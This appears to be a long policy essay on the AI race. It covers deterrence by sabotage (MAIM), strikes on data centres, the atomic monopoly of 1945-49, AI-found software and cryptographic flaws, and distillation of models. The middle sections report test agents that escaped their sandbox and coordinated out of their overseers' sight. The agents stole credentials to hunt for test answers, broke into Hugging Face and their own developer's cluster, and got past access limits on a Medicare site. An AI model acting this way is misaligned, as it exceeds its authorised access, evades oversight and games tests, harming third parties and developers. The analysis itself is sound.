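Hendrycks and Khoja, whom Patell and Guest quote, reject reassurance altogether because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Hendrycks prefers to rely on the threat of sabotage.

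### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state's bid for sole control of superintelligence would endanger its rivals. The state could dominate them if it kept control of its AI, and everyone would be at risk if it lost control. The rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and his coauthors think the rivals could do so fairly easily.

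Their proposed responses become more severe as milder ones fail:

1. Spies and hackers find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the weights or the training process, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres. In extreme circumstances, a state might also threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

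The worked example changes when the weaker state can sabotage the leader at little loss to itself. Suppose a covert operation lowers the weaker state's payoff by 0.05 and has a 50% chance of stopping the leader from gaining its advantage.

| Chance that the leader gains the advantage and exploits it | Value of waiting | Value of sabotage | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
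| 30% | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

On these invented figures, sabotage is the weaker state's best choice when the feared outcome is between 20% and 60% likely. Above 60%, the state prefers war. If sabotage were not an option, it would wait below 40% and fight above that. The option of sabotage therefore prevents war between 40% and 60%, but between 20% and 40% it leads a state to attack when it would otherwise have done nothing. The table assumes that the victim does not respond to sabotage by starting a war.

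Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because a state has little reason to start a project it knows its rivals will wreck. They compare this with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while sabotage is useful only before the leader succeeds, so rivals have to know when to act.

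Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the claim that MAIM describes what states will do from the claim that they should aim for it. A government could want the stand-off without being able to rely on it, or expect it and think it a disaster. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the strategy, complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable and seemed to be an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Hanson's warning that expecting a total war can bring one about applies here too.

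Delaney also suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China. A country with a serious AI industry can hope to catch up or win, and it could lose its own data centres if sabotage became normal. A nuclear power far behind in AI has neither reason to hold back. A stand-off that looks stable between the United States and China might therefore fail because a third country attacks.

### Objections to MAIM and its authors' answers

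To stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, a state must first know that the rival is close. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures. AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of facilities around the world. Satellite images can show a data centre's size, but not whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues count on espionage to find out, and also suggest inspections. But inspections would probably have to be intrusive. Vaynman and Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), note that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require access to a state's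 military and economic secrets.

**Red lines.** AI improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. A state that acts too early may be attacking an ordinary commercial product, and one that waits for proof may be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another in advance what they would attack, and how. They regard fully automated AI research as especially dangerous, which gives rivals something specific to watch for. This helps, but the share of research that AI does can also rise gradually.

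Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that it could be, if it were also more transparent, because the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is. Her argument depends on transparency, which racing states have little reason to provide. Miles Brundage sees haste itself as the danger, because competing developers neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

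**Dispersed data centres.** The leader can spread its chips over many sites, put them underground or keep some in reserve. This is a strong objection to bombing, and it is less effective against the early steps on the list, because an insider who corrupts a training run does the same damage whether the chips are in one building or fifty. Bombing also buys less time than one might expect. If a country's compute doubles every D and an attack destroys a fraction f of it, the loss sets the country back by

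D × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

If the victim's stock of chips doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the victim back one year, and destroying 90% sets it back 3.3 years, assuming the victim keeps building as fast as before. An attack that also stopped its supply of new chips would do much more harm. Software would keep improving, so the delay to the AI might be shorter.

The victim of a cyberattack or an air strike may hit back, and perhaps not only at data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and discuss beforehand how a conflict could escalate. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learn to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain, and the stand-off will become dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends partly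 on AI companies remaining poorly defended, although better security is desirable for many other reasons, including preventing theft.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied a game that the United States and China play only once. Each does best by sabotaging the other, although cooperation would produce the most growth. In repeated games, the fear of later retaliation can make cooperation the better choice. A decisive advantage would remove that fear for whoever gained it, so a single round may fairly describe the last stage of an AI race, even though the two countries have dealt with each other for decades.

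Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project. A state can protect the project so well that an attack would fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Threatening punishment works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more emphasis on resilience, and want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks whoever develops AGI first. A state that expected to survive in second place would have less reason to strike. In the worked example, its later position would then have some value.

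### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

Fearon's theory predicts preventive war when a state expects to become almost defenceless. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues published thirty years after the theory, he argues that AI is unlikely to make a nuclear-armed state that vulnerable. He gives the example of North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion because an attacker could lose cities to its nuclear weapons.

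Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's missiles. Fearon doubts that anybody could rely on this, because the attacker would have to coordinate an enormous number of actions and could never rehearse them under real conditions. If a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, three will survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 5%. To raise that chance to 99%, the attacker would need a success rate of roughly 99.997% for each warhead. This calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', but an attacker who exploited a flaw in the rival's command system might disable them all at once.

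In response, Fearon suggests that states could physically separate their nuclear command systems from other networks, use decoys, choose their moves at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country if missiles stopped working. Some of these measures would create new dangers, and he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But the rival would start working on countermeasures as soon as it saw the threat, and many of them don't require AGI.

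If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower has no good reason to attack a leader's data centres, because it will remain safe from conquest whatever the leader builds. But his argument doesn't cover most countries, which have no nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also do nothing to stop a leader from winning every market or quietly breaking into computer networks, and a government may not want to start a nuclear war over a stolen factory. Mueller stresses that states act on what they believe. A government that mistakenly expected to lose its deterrent could therefore attack.

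### Superpowers and AGI

American discussion of such attacks has mostly assumed that the United States would be the leader and others the saboteurs. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also considers the reverse. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. He doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, but assumes that it exists or is imminent and follows the two countries through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it.

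Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between them:

- It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could escape human control or pursue aims its makers did not intend, on a large scale.
- It could have further political effects at home and abroad.

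He emphasises that none of the gains is automatic, because a country with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks for it and perform them at an acceptable cost, which might prove unworkable. He also doubts that AGI is as central to China's AI community as it is to Silicon Valley.

If China nevertheless developed AGI first, Stokes would want the United States to be ready to reverse engineer the technology or steal it. He thinks China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify stealing it, but notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to collect technological secrets. The United States could also sabotage the Chinese system through infiltrators or hackers. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Missiles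 and bombs would be the last resort, and he calls them the most dangerous option. The United States might use them before or after China finished its AGI.

His formal recommendations are milder than the headlines. He wants the government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene, track the inputs and performance thresholds that would indicate AGI, and open channels for talks with China. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up such a channel.

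The reaction was mostly hostile. Wilkins mocked the idea of bombing data centres "to smithereens" and wrote that Stokes had treated AGI as inevitable, which confuses an assumption made for analysis with a forecast. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers and called strikes based on how China might use its data centres "the height of recklessness". In *Military strikes on China's data centers*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times likened talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It added that the global digital order will collapse if a country can label any rival's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

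TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks how the United States would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would have the same right to bomb American data centres. The second question is difficult for Stokes because the United States currently leads in AI, so any rule that lets a follower strike a leader favours China. The plan also fits awkwardly with his own analysis. If turning AGI into power takes time and may fail, the United States would have longer to copy China's AGI or adapt to it, and less reason to start a war over it.

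### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

A state had already attacked commercial data centres by the time Stokes published. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third commercial data centre, in Bahrain, was also hit. TechRadar writes that the attacks used missiles and took some American military capabilities offline.

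Data centres are large, fixed and full of fragile equipment, and building one costs vastly more than a Shahed drone. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use the Iranian attacks as an example of how a state can weaken a rival's AI by force. Their model of competition between states also includes electricity, water, data and skilled staff. Modern AI chips need so much power and cooling that a shortage of either leaves them idle. If a site has chips and electricity for 100 units of work but enough cooling water for only 40, it can do 40. An attacker can therefore target a pumping station or substation instead of the well-defended data centre. The model is qualitative, so it identifies such weak points without estimating how much damage an attack on each would do.

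The attacks are good evidence that cheap weapons can reach data centres near a hostile state, but weaker evidence that a rival could stop an AI project. Cloud customers lose service as soon as a site fails, but a developer can save copies of a partly trained model elsewhere and resume from the last one if it has enough other chips. The Gulf is also close to Iran, while most American and Chinese data centres are deep inside large, well-armed countries. Distance is not complete protection, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when it hid drones in lorries and used them to hit Russian bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. But such an attack takes months to prepare, and the victim will look for the next one.

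Iran gained no computing power from its attacks, but a follower that only wants to stop a leader does not need any.

### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have tried to use this lead to stop others from catching up, and the Soviet Union could have attacked before the American arsenal became overwhelming, but neither did.

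The American nuclear lead was smaller in practice than it looked. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. It stored them in pieces, and a team of about 40 men needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 of its bombers could carry them. By mid-1949 it had roughly 170 bombs, but its monopoly ended a few weeks later.

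Some people did want to use America's nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, the former head of the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times in the following years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech suggesting that the United States start a war to secure peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

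The United States had military as well as moral reasons for restraint. It had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet forces in eastern Germany were close enough to overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, and that the Soviet Union would probably not surrender. Much of the remaining industry could still have supplied the Soviet army. American planners also had poor maps and few agents, so they could not be sure of finding the Soviet bomb project.

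American officials also thought they had more time. Groves had suggested that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first bomb, because analysts had not finished examining the radioactive dust that American aircraft had collected from the explosion. With AI, a government might misjudge a rival's progress in the same way and have no similar physical evidence to reveal the mistake.

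The bargaining example can be adapted to the United States in 1948. Suppose it had a 90% chance of winning a war and could expect to keep half of the prize once both sides had the bomb. If its losses from war equalled 0.2 of the prize, attacking would have been worth 0.7, compared with 0.5 for waiting, and it should have attacked. Attacking stops being worthwhile once those losses exceed 0.4. American leaders evidently thought that a ruined Europe, a long land war and the killing of millions of civilians would be at least that bad. They could also accept the alternative, since the United States would still be a great power with a large arsenal even if it faced a nuclear-armed rival. A state that expected superintelligence to leave it with nothing would find waiting much harder to accept, so the peace of the 1940s is only limited reassurance about AI.

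The Soviet Union had even less opportunity to strike. The American plants were in Tennessee and Washington State, far beyond the reach of Soviet bombers, and the Soviet army in Europe could help deter an American attack in the meantime. In June 1948 the Soviet Union felt secure enough to blockade West Berlin, despite the American nuclear monopoly. The one serious campaign of sabotage in the race for the bomb was between countries already at war. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research. The plant was working again within months, and the Allies had to bomb it and then sink a ferry carrying its remaining stock.

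Stalin relied on copying the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, in reactors that needed uranium it initially lacked. It captured some in 1945, when a Soviet team found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, later recalled that this had saved about a year.

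## Can a stronger AI exploit the mistakes in a weaker party's systems?

Captured uranium helped the Soviet Union because defeated Germany could not take it back. An intruder who breaks into a rival's computers is in a weaker position, since the owner still has the machines and can switch them off. A leader can grow by exploiting a rival's mistakes only if the rival's systems contain usable flaws, the leader finds them before the rival fixes them, the leader keeps its access, and that access gives it productive capacity. The events of 2026 provide strong evidence for the first of these four conditions and almost none for the last.

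### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it did not plan to release (OpenAI, 2026). The test, ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse, left off the filters it uses on its public products, and given the models no direct access to the internet.

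The models were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents got out of their isolated environment through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They also used that service to leave notes for one another and divide up the work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, and soon combined leaked credentials (passwords and digital keys) with flaws unknown to Hugging Face to run their own commands on its servers.

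According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers and stole credentials for databases, code and cloud accounts. But they took little else. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which found that the only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models or published software. The effort was also wasted, since most of the agents already had the hidden answer. After reading about the test online, they believed OpenAI would check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

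Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate serious alarms from routine ones. Its staff then tried to analyse the record of more than 17,000 actions with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. A victim that had only closed models would have had to ask the models' owners for help, and in this case one of those owners was unknowingly the attacker.

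OpenAI was slower to notice. An internal team had seen some of the agents' messages and unauthorised internet use in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. The alert that led OpenAI to the full story came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

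After the break-in, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and arranged for serious alarms to reach someone within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some training and isolated its test machines more strictly. It now requires automatic monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning during any test in which they use tools. Staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

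It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the normal ChatGPT software and instructions. That is reassuring about accidents but matters less for the capture argument, because a leader that wanted to break into a rival's systems would also leave the safeguards off.

Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. A government in that position might mistake an accident for the start of a sabotage campaign.

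### Flaws that expert review missed

The flaws at Hugging Face were in one company's working software. The same month, Anthropic published a result on HAWK, a design that specialists had been trying to break for two years. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or software update really comes from its supposed sender. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped the model keep its ideas organised.

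The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before, and it halves the effective strength of the keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and no product used HAWK. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

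A flaw of this kind in a scheme already in use would be far more useful to an attacker than a flaw in one company's servers, because it would work against everyone who relied on the scheme. It would also take longer to repair. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has set a timetable for moving the country to quantum-resistant cryptography that runs until 2035. But Anthropic's other main result suggests that the oldest and most studied methods are much harder to break. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, weakened to seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is now 200 to 800 times faster, but it is still hopelessly impractical.

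Ordinary software has many more flaws than standard ciphers do. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a British government project used leading AI models to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems during its pilot. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that in the autumn of 2026, researchers using AI discovered two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Either flaw might have let an attacker control a web server without a password. Software also runs manufacturing lines, power switching and refrigeration, often on old equipment whose makers never expected it to be online. A rival's systems will almost certainly contain flaws.

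### Who finds the flaws first

So far, most attackers have been able to rely on familiar methods and old flaws. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* adds that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as a deceptive email or the misuse of a real account. AI-assisted attacks rose markedly from September. In November the NCSC said that attackers were still using old flaws but finding them faster. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes.

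CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports the NCSC's judgement that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is strong evidence about criminals who pair free hacking tools with cheap models. It is weaker evidence about a state or company with the best model. Attackers choose the easiest way in, so a firm that closes the easy routes leaves only the hard ones, which such a state or company could have the resources to use. The agents at Hugging Face needed flaws that nobody had reported, which routine updates would not have fixed. They also needed leaked credentials, which good practice could have denied them.

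Available measurements suggest that attackers exploit publicly known flaws faster than defenders fix them. The security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. By May 2025 the NCSC was also describing the interval in days and expected AI to shorten it further. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in the devices that connect them to the internet over the year, and the median repair took 32 days. An attacker who needs five days therefore has almost four weeks to use a typical flaw of this kind.

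Rushed repairs can also cause failures. Outages in November 2026 hit Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control, probably because organisations rushed out updates to keep ahead of AI-assisted attacks, according to TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*.

Defenders can repair a flaw that is not yet public if they find it before attackers do. Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company started Project Glasswing to use the model on the world's most critical software. Restricting early access gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

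A leader's head start may be short. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5, discussed in Lawfare, came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation found it competitive on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. The head start seems to last longest for the hardest work, which is also the work that would set a leader apart from an ordinary criminal.

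A rough calculation shows how thorough a defender would have to be. Suppose a system has 100 exploitable flaws and the attacker's AI has a 60% chance of finding each one.

| Share of flaws the defender finds and fixes first | Flaws the attacker can still find, on average | Chance that it finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 6% |

These figures imply that the defender has to be nearly perfect, but the table assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which is too pessimistic when they have similar tools. Two parties that run the same model on the same code will mostly find the same flaws, and the defender can start earlier because it has the code first. A defender with a model one generation older will miss the flaws that only the newer model can find. If it gets an equally good model six months after the leader and needs another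 month to install the repairs, the leader has seven months to exploit those flaws.

An attacker also usually needs more than one flaw. The agents had to combine several to get from their test environment to Hugging Face's servers, and each extra barrier gives the defender another chance to notice or stop an intruder. The NCSC warned in July 2026 that the most advanced AI could shift the balance towards attackers, Futurescot reports. It wants defenders to use their own AI agents, some to look for weaknesses and others to respond to intrusions as they happen. Which side benefits will probably depend on how far apart their models are and how quickly the weaker side acts on what its own model finds. A leader with an exclusive model could expect to get into many of its rival's systems.

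### How long an intruder can stay

Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face had the weaker AI, but it could cancel passwords, rebuild servers and disconnect machines, and the agents could not stop it. Once an owner knows about an intruder, owning the systems matters more than the quality of either side's models.

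On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told it to look up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished summary statistics and internal file names, and TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* adds that it wrote files to an internal server. The site held no individual patients' records, and the government found no evidence of a wider intrusion into its network.

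The Australian government did not notice the breach and might never have found out if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public mailbox. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and ordered an investigation, which will also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later revealed delays in Canberra as well.

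The agent looked up some figures and had no reason to stay, so the case shows that an intrusion can go undetected but not that an AI can remain inside a system for months. Human hackers can remain that long. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years by behaving like an ordinary administrator and doing very little. American officials think the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a future conflict.

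Repairing one flaw may not end an intrusion either. OpenAI finished rebuilding the package service that its agents had been misusing on 8 July, and the agents found another way through it to the internet that same day.

### What an intruder can produce with

An intruder who does almost nothing can go unnoticed for years, but one who runs someone else's machines for profit is easier to detect, because the owner's own jobs slow down, electricity use rises and unfamiliar programs appear. Criminals who hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency face this problem, since the victim eventually sees the bill. They show that intruders can use stolen computing power productively, though usually on a small scale and not for long.

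Even a fully successful seizure gains the leader little if it is brief. In the earlier example, the leader has 100,000 AI chips and the rival has 80,000. If the leader secretly runs its own work on a tenth of the rival's chips for two and a half days, about as long as the agents stayed inside Hugging Face, it gains as much computing as its own chips deliver in five hours. If it uses all 80,000 for the same period, it gains two days' worth. Using a tenth of them for a whole year would raise its computing power by only 8%. To change the balance, the leader would have to hold most of the rival's chips for months, and the rival would notice on the first day.

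Stolen designs, code and model weights are more valuable to an intruder because they stay useful after the owner has shut the intruder out. A few days of access could therefore matter a great deal if the intruder reached the right files. Some of a model's abilities can also be copied through ordinary queries, without any intrusion.

Otherwise, the largest effects of cyberattacks on production have come from stopping it. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 halted its factories for weeks and cost it more than $260 million in direct losses, but no one else used the idle plants to build cars. Attackers can make money from such damage by demanding a ransom, but negotiating takes work. When one American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, they replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently," according to a Reuters report relayed by TechRadar. Those attackers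 could break into more companies than they could negotiate with. If AI did the bargaining too, they would collect more ransoms, but they would still not be running anyone's factory.

AI agents have thus shown that they can enter well-run systems by finding flaws the owners missed. No public case shows an AI, or a state using one, holding a rival's productive capacity and running it for its own benefit against the owner's will. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went a small step in that direction by taking over a computing environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and using it as their base for the rest of the campaign. They needed very little computing power there, which made the theft easier to sustain.

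The agents got further inside OpenAI. They first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and between then and 19 July they repeatedly regained unauthorised access, ending with full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An AI developer cannot keep its own models out of its data centres, as Hugging Face could keep out a stranger, because it needs the data centres to run them. An AI system acting on its own might therefore find its developer's machines easier to take over than a rival's. In July 2026 OpenAI could still stop the tests, and it began to do so on the day of the alert. It later also paused part of its training, which set back its research considerably.

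## Can a rival's AI models be copied or stolen?

A rival can copy an AI model by distillation, which reproduces some of its behaviour in a different model, or by stealing the weights, which are the model itself. The rival keeps what it has copied even after the owner shuts it out. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an enormous scale, but known thefts of weights are rare.

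### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gives a token the probability p and the student gives it q, training reduces

−Σ p log q,

summed over every possible token. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

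Outsiders generally cannot train a student on a commercial model's word probabilities, because its owner shows them only the finished text. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that they train the student to predict the teacher's answers. This loses a lot of information. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "river" 70% of the time and "stream" 20% of the time. Each answer shows only one word, so a customer would need about 400 answers to the same prompt to estimate the 20% to within roughly two percentage points. Distillers instead collect answers to millions of different prompts and accept a rougher copy.

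Distillers can also use the teacher model for other work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers asking its model Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide and to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Some distillers have a model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked.

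Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can transfer, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. According to *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, the large gains in ability now come from reinforcement learning, and distilled examples mostly provide a starting point for it. That starting point can still save a lot of computing. If a model solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will almost always contain no successes, and the model will learn nothing from it. If training on distilled examples first raises the success rate to one in 20, 96% of such batches will contain at least one success.

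### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns the same month.

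The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing foreign organisations, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". Kratsios promised to share information with the companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) thought these steps would help somewhat but would not stop the campaigns, and compared them to the ineffective measures the United States had tried during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

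The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported began the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a company that examined each account separately would see little wrong. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

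On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies listed 18 American models that they believed Moonshot had distilled, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They also objected to the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training one of DeepSeek's models, because it left out the cost of the distilled data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes their view that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying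 that Beijing ordered them.

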